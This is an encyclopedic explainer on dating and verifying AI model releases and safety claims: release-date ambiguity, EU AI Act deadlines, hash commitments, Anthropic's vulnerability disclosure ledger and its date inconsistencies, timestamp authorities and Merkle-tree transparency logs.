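# Timestamping and official registration of AI model releases and safety claims

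## What it means to date a model release or a safety claim

Timestamping a document means attaching evidence of when it existed that people can check without trusting its author. Registration means entering something in an official list kept by a public body. Notaries, patent offices and land registries have long done one or the other. In artificial intelligence, both practices apply to models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to what developers say about them. A developer may state that it released a model on a certain day, that the model had passed certain tests by then, or that its researchers reached a result before anyone else. Some of these dates now carry legal consequences, and outsiders often have only the developer's word for them.

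A release makes a model available to people outside the company that built it, either to chosen partners (limited access) or to ordinary customers (general access). A safety claim is a statement by a developer or tester about a model's dangerous abilities, behaviour or safeguards. Many such claims appear in a system card (some companies say "model card"), the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Both releases and safety claims are hard to date because a single model passes through half a dozen events that someone could reasonably call its release.

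### One model, many dates

A model's training has no clear end date. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, trains a model on a large mass of text, then fine-tunes it, saving snapshots (also called checkpoints) along the way. In practice, training ends when the company stops and picks a snapshot to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that its tests cover the final snapshots unless the text notes otherwise. The exceptions matter because a test of an earlier snapshot, however well dated, evaluates a slightly different model from the one customers get.

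Internal deployment, or use inside the company, can begin well before outsiders see a model. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Outside testers usually come next. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent the weeks before Fable 5's launch trying to break its safeguards. Dates for outside testing are typically no more exact than that. Many models had outside testing of undisclosed length, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation that Claude Opus 4.6 researched and its human editor spot-checked.

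The next date is the launch, which for Fable 5 was two events. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards, and released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, with some safeguards lifted. The system card is dated 9 June 2026. On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a government order barring foreign nationals from both models, and it switched them off for every customer. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The gap was 19 days, but the headline of Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts it at two weeks, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* puts it at three.

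### Availability by country

A claim that a model is "generally available" also needs to specify where. The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It compared 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the US, 11% were released late or not at all in the EU, and 7% in the UK. The dataset's 68 cases of delay or non-release probably count each market separately, since those percentages work out to roughly 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

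The researchers attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, and nine to factors such as computing capacity, language support or an unfinished product. They based the attribution on public sources and call it tentative. They also put late releases and releases that never happened in one category, so the figures don't show how long a typical delay lasted.

Claude 3 Opus shows how a model can have more than one release date. Its web app reached the EU 71 days after the US, while the model ranked as the most capable available. Its API, the interface developers use to build the model into their own programs, opened in both places on the same day. A programmer and a member of the public in Paris could therefore correctly give release dates 71 days apart.

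### What databases record

Researchers who study AI progress mostly take their dates from databases, whose compilers have to choose which event to record. The research organisation Epoch AI has separate columns for a version's release date and a publication date in its table of benchmark scores. Many developers also include a date in the identifier used to call a model, and the release, publication and identifier dates often differ.

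| Model (developer) | Date in the identifier | Version release date | Publication date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 20 December 2024 |
| GPT-4o, November version (OpenAI) | 20 November 2024 | 20 November 2024 | 13 May 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 14 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 |
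| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 23 September 2025 | 24 September 2025 | 5 September 2025 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | none | 27 January 2026 | 2 February 2026 |

In this table, the dates in OpenAI's model identifiers match the release dates, while those in Anthropic's are eight and 23 days before release. Anthropic's identifiers don't always predate release, since the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries its release date. For GPT-4o, the publication date is for the original model and the release date is for a later version. Kimi K2.5's publication date is six days after its release.

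Epoch AI defines the publication date in its table as "the publication, announcement, or release date", so one column covers three different events. When its staff know only the month, they enter the 15th, and when they know only the year, they enter 1 July. The entry for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a release date of 14 March and a publication date of 15 March, and a reader using the table alone cannot tell whether the 15th is the actual day or a placeholder. The table also gives a release date of 8 May 2026 for Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which Epoch lists as "Unreleased".

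Epoch documents its dating rules, and few others do. Anyone who uses a date from its database also needs to use Epoch's definition of that date.

### Who relies on the dates

Release dates matter most to regulators. Under the EU's AI Act, a company's duties for a general-purpose model start when it places the model on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines this as first making the model available in the Union by any route, including an API, a download or a cloud service. The definition also covers a model that a company uses only internally, if the use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU, so the date that counts in law can be that of an internal deployment.

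A one-day difference in release date can change a provider's compliance deadline by two years. Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while for later models the duties apply from the start. Epoch dates xAI's Grok 4 to 9 July 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 7 August 2025. If both reached the EU on those days, xAI has until August 2027 to comply for Grok 4, but OpenAI had to comply for GPT-5 at release. Even before release, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 computing operations, or after it becomes known that it will.

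Dates are also used in arguments about the rules themselves. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, who co-wrote the GovAI study, urging policymakers to weigh delays in access when they design AI rules.

In copyright and similar lawsuits, a plaintiff may need to show that a work was online when a developer collected its data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on, partly so that rightsholders can enforce their rights. The dates in these summaries are often too imprecise for that. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reviewed the summaries it could find and reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most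 providers name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which dated edition they used. A publisher then cannot work out which of its pages were in the training data.

Buyers need to know which model they bought and which documents described it at the time. One of Fable 5's safeguards changed between its launch and 11 June, when Anthropic revised the system card to match, but the model's name stayed the same.

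Researchers use release dates to measure the speed of the field. Epoch estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The method text circulating as *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* treats release dates as "observed without uncertainty". The day of a given event may well be certain, but which event counts as the release is less so. The two dates for o3 are 117 days apart, nearly as long as the estimated lag, though o3 does not distort the estimate, which covers a later period. The estimate also leaves out models that developers keep for their own use, because Epoch runs its benchmarks only on models its staff can access.

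Rival laboratories also watch each other's release dates because some companies' risk policies let them weaken their own safeguards in response to what a competitor has released. GovAI criticised this approach in its annual report for 2025. Under such a policy, a company's safeguards can depend on whether a rival's model counts as released, and to whom.

### Five things a record has to prove

A good record of a release or a safety claim shows that it existed by a certain time, that it did not exist before an earlier time, who issued it, which model it concerns, and that nobody has changed it or left part of it out.

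Proof that something existed by a certain time guards against backdating. Suppose a developer announces in December that it discovered a dangerous ability in its model in March. Others will want evidence from March that the developer could not have made later. Such evidence sets only the latest possible date for the discovery, which may have happened earlier.

Proof that something did not exist before a certain time guards against passing off old work as new. Such proof matters when a developer says that it reran its safety tests after the last change to a model. The usual method is to include a fact in the document that nobody could have known earlier. The programmer Simon Willison published an accidental example on 9 August 2026, a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, the standing instructions that Anthropic puts in front of each conversation (Willison, 2026). The passage mentions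 that the US Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June and that access returned on 1 July. Its author almost certainly wrote it no earlier than 1 July, and it existed by 9 August if the date on Willison's page is correct, which leaves a window of about six weeks. The window applies only to the passage. Other parts of the prompt could be older, and so could the model, whose training data ended before these events.

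The issuer is easy to take for granted when a document sits on a company's website and much harder to establish once copies circulate.

Developers have misidentified the model a claim concerns in their own documents. The day after it published the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two days after the Fable 5 card appeared, the company corrected several figures that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable". AIAL found that Google covers a whole "Gemma/Gemini Pro family" with one training summary, despite significant differences between the models. A name is a weak way to identify a model. The weights are better, but they would not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which differ only in the safeguards around them. A record of what a tester tested needs to identify the weights and the safeguards, and sometimes the settings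 as well.

Later edits can change the meaning of a claim. The executive summary of the Fable 5 card originally gave the model's alignment risk, the danger that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, as "low". On 25 June Anthropic corrected this to "very low", to match the body of the document, and noted the change in a list at the front. In a later card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its assessment to "low rather than very low", citing new uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Because of these changes within a few months, the accuracy of the statement "Anthropic rates the alignment risk as low" depends on which card and version it refers to. Omissions are harder to detect than alterations. If a developer runs ten tests and publishes nine, its report may still be authentic, correctly dated and unaltered. Detecting the omission requires an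 earlier list of the tests the developer planned to run, or a transparency log, which is a public list designed to reveal later deletions.

### What a hash proves, and what a signature proves

Most technical answers to these problems use two tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short, fixed-length fingerprint computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns any file, from a single word to a terabyte of model weights, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the slightest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

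Let H(m) be the hash of a file m. H is useful because three things are infeasible: recovering m from H(m), except by guessing m and checking; finding another file with the same hash as a given m; and finding any two different files that share a hash. The third property stops a developer from preparing a flattering report and a damning one with the same hash, publishing the hash, and deciding later which report to show. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 by brute force would take around 2^128 attempts, a 39-digit number.

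A hash by itself proves only that two files are identical. If a developer publishes the hash of a model's weights, anyone who downloads the weights can recompute it and confirm that they have the same file. Customers can't do this for a model behind an API, because they receive its answers but not its weights. The version-control system git labels each saved state of a program with a hash, and Epoch plans to tie every benchmark run to one of these labels so that others can see exactly which code produced a score. A hash doesn't record a date or an author, and anyone can compute the hash of someone else's published report. It also doesn't show whether the report is true.

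A digital signature identifies the author of a file. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file, the signer's software computes the file's hash and combines it with the secret key to produce the signature, a short string of data. Anyone with the file, the signature and the public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. The check fails if even one character of the file has changed.

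A signature alone links a file to a key and shows that the file has not changed since it was signed. Linking the key to a company requires something more, such as a certificate from a body that has checked the company's identity, and a thief who has the secret key can sign as well as its owner. A signature does not show whether the contents are true or complete, or prove when the file was signed. Signing software can usually add a date, but it takes the time from the signer's own computer, so a signer can make an August document look like one from June by setting the clock back.

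## Proving possession of a secret result with a published hash

A developer sometimes holds a result that it cannot safely publish yet, such as a flaw in software that millions of people still run. It can publish a hash of the result at once and the result itself later. When the result comes out, anyone can hash it and, if the two values match, conclude that the document existed when the hash first appeared. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment and the original document its preimage.

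### Commit and reveal, step by step

The author computes c = H(m), the hash of the document m, and publishes c. Months later the author publishes m, and readers check that H(m) equals c. For this to work, nobody should be able to learn m from c, which cryptographers call hiding. The author should also be unable to produce a second document m′ with H(m′) = c, which they call binding.

Hiding fails more easily, because a hash conceals only what people cannot guess. Suppose a laboratory finds a weakness in a widely used encryption or signature algorithm and wants to keep the algorithm's name secret for now, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their joint statement of December 2026. It publishes c = H(m), where m is just the name. An outsider can list the 20 most likely names, a₁ to a₂₀, hash each one and check whether any H(aᵢ) = c. The search takes a fraction of a second and does not require breaking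 the hash function.

Adding a random value to the hash prevents this guessing. The laboratory generates a secret string r of 256 random bits and publishes c = H(r ‖ m), where ‖ joins two strings end to end. To test a single name, the outsider has to try up to 2^256 values of r. When the laboratory is ready, it publishes r and m, and readers recompute the hash. Each commitment needs a fresh r, since revealing a reused r would let outsiders test guesses against every other commitment that used it.

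The laboratory also has to fix the length of r in advance. Otherwise, it could open a string ending in "ECDSA" either as ECDSA or, by claiming that "EC" was the end of r, as DSA, a different signature algorithm.

A hash does not identify who made it, so a rival could copy c from the laboratory's website, post it as its own and claim the result once the laboratory publishes r and m. The laboratory can prevent this by including its name in m.

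### Fifteen hashes for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it had found thousands of serious flaws, and that more than 99% of all the flaws it found had no patch yet. Describing the unpatched flaws would have helped attackers, so they published 15 SHA-3-224 hashes instead. Seven are hashes of written reports, and eight are hashes of proofs of concept, which are programs that demonstrate a flaw. The subjects include attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and three flaws in cryptography libraries. These hashes hide their contents without a random value added before hashing, because an outsider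 has no realistic chance of guessing the exact text of a whole report or program.

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document no later than 90 plus 45 days after Anthropic reported the flaw to the affected party. They also said they would release one Linux report after a patch, and two documents on closed-source systems "when the issues have been addressed". Those conditions would never be met if a flaw were never fixed, so only the 135-day limit commits them to a date. The hash can't enforce that limit, because it fixes what a document contains but doesn't make its author publish it. A footnote also warns that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

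Their explanation of why the scheme works is half right. They rely on preimage resistance, the difficulty of working back from a hash to its document, and add that "for similar reasons" they could not later reveal a different document with the same hash. That second claim rests on collision resistance, which stops an author from preparing two documents with the same hash in advance. To cheat, an author would make trivial changes to both a real exploit and a harmless file, for example, until a version of one had the same hash as a version of the other.

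Finding a collision takes far fewer attempts than finding a preimage. Among k documents there are about k²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−n for an n-bit hash, so a match becomes likely at around 2^(n/2) documents. For SHA-3-224 that is about 2^112 attempts, compared with 2^224 for a preimage. Because 2^112 is a 34-digit number, the 15 hashes do in practice bind Anthropic to the documents it hashed. The distinction matters for older functions such as MD5, where anyone can make two files with the same hash on a laptop, but nobody has a practical way to recover an unguessable file from its hash.

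A copy of the post saved on 17 July still shows all 15 hashes. That was 101 days after publication, so Anthropic had not necessarily missed a 135-day deadline, which runs from its private report of a flaw to the vendor. For any flaw reported by the day of the post, the deadline was no later than 20 August, but readers had no list of the report dates.

### The disclosure ledger

On 22 May 2026 Anthropic launched a public dashboard for the flaws its models find. Coopersmith (2026) announced it the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to the public open-source security mailing list oss-security, and quoted the dashboard's total of 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities. The post dates that figure independently of Anthropic's website.

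The dashboard includes a ledger of commitments, one for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, all SHA-3-512 hashes (Anthropic, 2026). By then Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of the affected software, who had patched 629 of them.

Anthropic reveals each entry in stages. Before it notifies the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and a commitment date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the entry's status, severity ratings and discovery date. When the disclosure window closes, it adds the finding's identifier, the project and the bug type, and publishes a "finding card" that includes the preimage.

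Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) sets out what the preimage contains. It is a small text file in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with its fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them, so that there is only one way to write a given record. The fields cover:

- the finding's identifier, project, title and type of bug
- the version of the code and the location of the flaw
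- when Anthropic created the record and when it discovered the flaw
- the severity ratings from Claude and from the outside security firm that reviewed the finding
- a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw
- the SHA-256 hash of any proof of concept, which lets Anthropic commit to the program without including it

Anything unknown, or left out, when Anthropic computed the hash appears as "null".

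Anthropic's card *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* (2026) describes a function in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, that copies data into a 32-byte space without checking that it fits. Claude and the security firm Trail of Bits both rated the flaw as low severity. The preimage holds a title, a one-sentence description and a creation time of 29 March, with "null" for the technical details, the steps to reproduce and the proof of concept. To check it, a reader downloads preimage.json, runs `openssl dgst -sha3-512 preimage.json` and compares the 128-character result with the ledger. A match shows that nobody has changed the text since the hash appeared, but not that the flaw is real. The evidence that it is real is Trail of Bits' verdict of "true positive". According to the card, Anthropic had not reproduced the flaw by running the code.

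The hash in this comparison has to come from a copy of the ledger made before the reveal. The finding card shows the hash and the preimage together, but anyone can produce a matching pair in a second, so a match on the card doesn't prove that the hash was published earlier.

No field in the OpenSC preimage is a random value. To uncover the entry's contents early, an outsider would have had to guess the exact wording, the creation time to the second and an identifier ending in eight arbitrary-looking characters. That was probably hard enough to prevent this, but a 256-bit random field would have removed the doubt with almost no extra effort.

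The file also has no field naming the model. The OpenSC card credits Claude Mythos Preview with the discovery, but the hash covers only the finding. Anthropic's April announcement was about what this model could do, and a ledger hash is not evidence for that part of the claim.

The ledger does not reveal the files behind the April hashes either. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 · freebsd/freebsd-src* (2026) describes a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Two of the 15 hashes are probably for a report and a proof of concept of this flaw. Anthropic sent the report to FreeBSD's maintainers on 18 March, so its 135 days ended on 31 July. The card describes the flaw in detail, but its hash is of a new document, and its proof-of-concept field is "null". Checking the two April hashes would require exact copies of the original files. Another April hash covers a cryptography library's certificate flaw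 that became public on the day of the post. At least two flaws on the dashboard could fit, one in the Botan library and one in wolfSSL, and readers cannot tell which it is without the original report.

### Commitment dates that precede the hash

Anthropic now claims less for the ledger's dates than it did at first. According to the ledger's early text, reposted by ThreatCluster as *Disclosure ledger*, Anthropic publishes each hash "immediately as proof of possession". In the dashboard's early introduction, Anthropic also wrote that a hash made it possible to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". By November, Anthropic had added the caveat that "Date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date when it computed the hash or first listed it.

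The table below shows how large the gap can be for opened entries. It compares the OpenSC and FreeBSD entries with three others: Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026), *ANT-2026-1BCAFJCC · torvalds/linux* (2026) and *ANT-2026-ZQ8AY22X · craftcms/cms* (2026), which concerns a system for running websites. All dates are in 2026.

| Software | Report sent | Patch released | Creation time in the preimage | "Committed" | "Publicly revealed" |
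|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 18 March | 20 April | 14 May | 19 March | 2 June |
| Linux | 23 March | 11 April | 14 May | 24 March | 17 August |
| Botan | 27 March | 6 April | 14 May | 28 March | 2 June |
| OpenSC | 3 March | 29 March | 29 March | 9 April | 17 August |
| Craft CMS | 18 February | 18 February | 29 March | 8 May | 20 May |

Botan's commitment date is 28 March, but the hashed text contains a creation time of 14 May, so nobody could have hashed that text in March. The creation times in the Botan, FreeBSD and Linux texts all fall within ten seconds of each other. This suggests that Anthropic loaded older findings into a database in one batch, eight days before the ledger opened.

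For FreeBSD and Linux, the commitment date matches the discovery time in the preimage to the minute, so Anthropic apparently copied one into the other. The discovery times are also doubtful, because both fall a day after Anthropic sent its report to the maintainer. They more likely record when somebody logged the findings.

The OpenSC and Craft CMS entries do not have this problem, since their commitment dates come after their creation times. But those dates also come after the patches, by 11 days for OpenSC and 79 for Craft CMS, so the hashes cannot show that Anthropic knew of the flaws before anyone else did. Anthropic's reports to the maintainers are better evidence, because the maintainers have their own copies and can confirm when they arrived.

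The reveal dates have a similar weakness. Garrity (2026), an analyst at the security company VulnCheck, found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic had updated the ledger only in bulk, and that a reveal date was not the day readers could first see the finding. Garrity saw no update between the launch in May and late August. If that is right, the FreeBSD and Botan details became public nearly three months after their stated reveal date of 2 June.

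Anthropic has since changed the cards' labels and time zone too. "Reported to tracker" is now "Discovered or logged", and the dates are in UTC instead of Pacific Time. The Linux entry's reveal, at 17:36 Pacific Time on 17 August, falls on 18 August in UTC.

These problems arise because the committer supplies the date of the hash. That date is trustworthy only when someone else records it, for example through the independent timestamps described in the next section.

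### Opening only the correct forecast

Hiding and binding do not stop an author from committing to every possible answer. Four yes-or-no questions about the coming year have 2^4 = 16 possible combinations of answers. A forecaster can write out all 16, add a random value to each and publish the 16 hashes. A year later, the forecaster opens only the one that came true. The opened forecast is authentic and dates from a year earlier, but it required no foresight.

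The trick fails if readers can see all 16 hashes together, so the forecaster has to scatter them across different places or delete the failures. A list whose entries can't be removed prevents deletion, but the forecaster could still keep a second list elsewhere or never open 15 of the entries. Preventing this requires a rule that every commitment goes on one list and that the author opens all of them by a fixed date. Carlini and colleagues came close to this in April, when they listed 15 hashes and promised to open every one, so that any left closed would be conspicuous.

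Anthropic states that "hashes are never removed" from its ledger. It marks an entry as withdrawn if it retracted the finding, if the flaw turned out to be already known, or if an edit to the details produced a new hash. It marks an entry as a duplicate if it later found that another of its own entries covers the same bug. An advisory number published by mistake stays on the page with a line through it, and a wrong patch date stays in the finding's timeline as a correction. If Anthropic withdraws a finding but leaves it revealed, the whole card remains. If it takes back the reveal, it keeps the hash and withholds the preimage, so only people who saved the preimage can still check the hash.

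In September, Garrity counted 2,736 entries in the ledger, of which 245 (about 9%) had been withdrawn and two were duplicates. Anthropic later found many more duplicates among the findings it had reported, and as a result three of its published totals were lower in November than in October. An entry that Anthropic withdraws before the reveal shows only a hash and a date, so an outsider cannot tell whether it was withdrawn to correct a typo or because the finding was a false alarm. Such an entry looks the same as one of the forecaster's 15 closed hashes, but the ledger has the advantage that readers can count the withdrawn entries.

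Nothing outside Anthropic enforces the rule against deletion. Each version of the dashboard, such as revision 40 of 2 November, carries a checksum, which is a SHA-3-512 hash of its machine-readable data. The checksum lets readers confirm that their copy of the data matches the page. They would also need a copy from before the deletion to catch a missing entry.

The ledger also leaves out false alarms that Anthropic discarded before deciding to report them. By November Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, and the ledger held 7,349 entries. This omission does less harm for software flaws than it would for forecasts, because a maintainer can test whether a flaw is real, however many wrong guesses came before it. But nobody can work out the models' error rate from the ledger alone.

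### What the critics asked for

The main complaint about the April announcement concerned the model's error rate. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the published examples "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 reviewed reports, but it had not disclosed how often the model flagged sound code. Hashes could not have answered this complaint, since a hash of a false alarm looks like any other hash.

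The dashboard also shows that outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94.2% of them as real flaws. That figure includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic chose and engaged the firms, and it prioritizes serious findings, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that no firm had reviewed. Schneier and Lie wanted the false-alarm rate for the model's unfiltered output, which the dashboard does not give.

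The hashes help only with severity ratings. Claude's rating is part of the hashed text, so if the hash was public before a maintainer gave a verdict, Anthropic cannot quietly lower the rating after the maintainer disagrees. Disagreement is common. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The outside firms were closer to Claude and gave the same rating on 88% of 1,868 findings, but they agreed on only 170 of the 302 that Claude rated critical.

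Other complaints concerned deadlines. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found that ten entries were still closed in June after the 90 days that Anthropic's policy allows, and that 168 more would reach that limit within a month. In a 1 May copy of the policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the company reserves the right to adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances and states that it will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details. By June, when Garrity quoted the policy, the wait was 45 days.

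Garrity also noticed in June that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had described in full in April. The dashboard listed it by November. In September, the dashboard counted 421 patched findings, but the ledger showed 202 as fixed. Some of that gap may come from the staged reveal, if Anthropic does not mark a patched flaw as fixed until its window closes.

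## Getting someone else to vouch for the time

Anthropic's ledger could show a commitment date nearly seven weeks older than the text it covered because Anthropic filled in the date itself. A developer can rule this out by sending the hash to an outside party that records when it arrived. Readers then have to trust the outside party, which may be careless, lose its records or help a friend backdate a document. Much of the research on timestamping aims to reduce the need for that trust.

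### Chains of requests

Inventors used to date their ideas in notebooks with numbered, sewn-in pages, because adding an entry later would leave traces. Digital files can be changed without leaving such traces. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes how to get the same protection with hashes.

A timestamping service could receive a document, note the time and keep a copy. It would see its clients' secrets and have to store all their files, but both problems disappear if clients send only a hash. If the service also signs the hash together with the time, the client can check at once that both are correct, and the service has nothing to store. A dishonest service could still sign a false time.

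To prevent that, Haber and Stornetta put data from earlier requests into every new certificate. The certificate for the nth request is

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ; Lₙ)

where tₙ is the time, idₙ identifies the client and yₙ is the hash that the client sent. Lₙ links the certificate to the previous one:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

The service signs Cₙ and sends it to the client. When the next request comes in, the service also sends that client the new requester's identity.

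Suppose a laboratory asks the service in June for a certificate dated March. Other clients already hold the March certificates, which don't include the laboratory's hash, and the service would have to find a collision in the hash function H to insert it. The service can't postdate a certificate either, because it would need hashes from requests that nobody has made yet. A sceptic can check a certificate by asking client n+1 for the next one, which should contain yₙ, then asking client n+2, and so on. The service could then cheat only by inventing a chain of fake clients longer than the sceptic is willing to check.

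The scheme fails if the neighbouring clients lose their certificates. Haber and Stornetta therefore suggested linking each request to the next k requests, so that any one of k clients can answer a challenge.

They also described a version with no central service. A public formula turns the hash y into a list of k users, who serve as witnesses by each signing y with the current time. Someone seeking a false timestamp needs a document whose hash selects only accomplices. If a fraction ε of users would cooperate, finding one takes about ε^(−k) attempts. With half of all users corrupt, 100 witnesses raise this to 2^100 attempts. With 90% corrupt, about 660 witnesses give the same protection.

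A chain is also harder to rewrite if its hashes are published. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has run a chain of this type since 1995, and in 2018 the chain's current hash appeared in *The New York Times*. To change that hash, Surety would have to replace the newspaper in every library that kept it.

### Timestamp authorities

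A simpler method drops the chain and relies on a timestamp authority, an independent service that signs a hash together with the current time. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, wrote the internet standard for these services, known as RFC 3161. An exchange has four steps:

1. The client hashes the file and sends the authority the hash, the name of the hash function and usually a nonce, a random number that the client uses only once.
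2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length, and should refuse any hash function it knows to be weak. It never sees the file.
3. The authority puts the hash, the time, a serial number, the nonce and a reference to its own rules into a token. It signs the token with a key that it uses for nothing else.
4. The client checks that the hash and nonce match what it sent, that the signature is the authority's, and that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate. A matching nonce shows that the reply is not a replay of an old one.

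Anyone with the file and the token can later recompute the hash and check the signature without contacting the developer. The token doesn't name the requester, because the authority doesn't check who that is, so the developer's name has to be in the file.

A token can also include the accuracy of its time. Two tokens show which file came first only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies, unless a single authority issued both and guarantees the order of its tokens. If two laboratories get tokens 1.5 seconds apart, from authorities each accurate to one second, neither can prove it was first.

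RFC 3161 does not protect against a dishonest authority. An authority that sets its clock back can sign a March date in June, and the token will pass every check. The standard also allows an organisation to run an authority for internal use. Outsiders have no more reason to believe its tokens than a date the organisation typed in itself.

Theft of the authority's signing key is worse, because the thief can give any document any date. The authority then has to revoke its certificate, and readers can no longer trust any token signed with that key, including the genuine ones. To limit the damage, Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, which may help separate real tokens from forgeries, and that the client get a second token from a different authority. The second token takes one more request, so a developer with an important claim has little reason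 to skip it.

If an authority revokes a key that nobody has stolen, its old tokens stay valid only if it records the reason. Otherwise, readers must treat all of them as invalid.

Timestamps also help with signatures. Suppose a developer signs a test report in June, and a thief steals its signing key in August. After the developer revokes the key, the June signature looks no different from one the thief made and backdated. A token from June that covers the signature shows that the developer signed before the theft.

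### Merkle trees and transparency logs

Checking a long chain takes many steps. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) replaced the chain with a tree, which they compared to a knockout tournament. The service hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. It publishes only this last hash, called the root. Computer scientists call the structure a Merkle tree, after Ralph Merkle, who had used it for another purpose.

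With seven entries, the leaf hashes are h₁ to h₇. The next level holds h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ and h₅₆, with h₇ unpaired at this level. The level above holds h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄) and h₅₆₇ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇), and the root is H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇).

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For the fourth entry, it consists of h₃, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇. The reader hashes the entry to get h₄, combines it with h₃ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines that with h₅₆₇. If the result equals the published root, the entry was in the tree when the operator computed the root.

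Each extra level doubles the number of entries a tree can hold, so an inclusion proof in a tree of N entries needs at most log₂ N hashes, rounded up. A proof for Anthropic's ledger, which has 7,349 entries, would need at most 13. The last entry would need only seven, because the right-hand side of the tree is incomplete. At 64 bytes per SHA-3-512 hash, the longest proof would take 832 bytes, compared with about 470 kilobytes for the full list of hashes.

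A transparency log is a growing Merkle tree whose operator regularly signs and publishes the current root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies the best-known example, which records the certificates that tell browsers which key belongs to which website. Site owners watch the log for certificates they never asked for. The design adds one prefix to the data before hashing a leaf and a different one before hashing a pair, which stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

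Readers can also use a consistency proof to check that the operator has not removed or changed old entries. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has seven. The old root was H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆), and the new one is H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇)). The operator sends h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇, and the reader uses them to compute both roots. If the results match the saved root and the current one, the first six entries are the same and in the same order. For a log of 7,349 entries, the proof needs at most 14 hashes.

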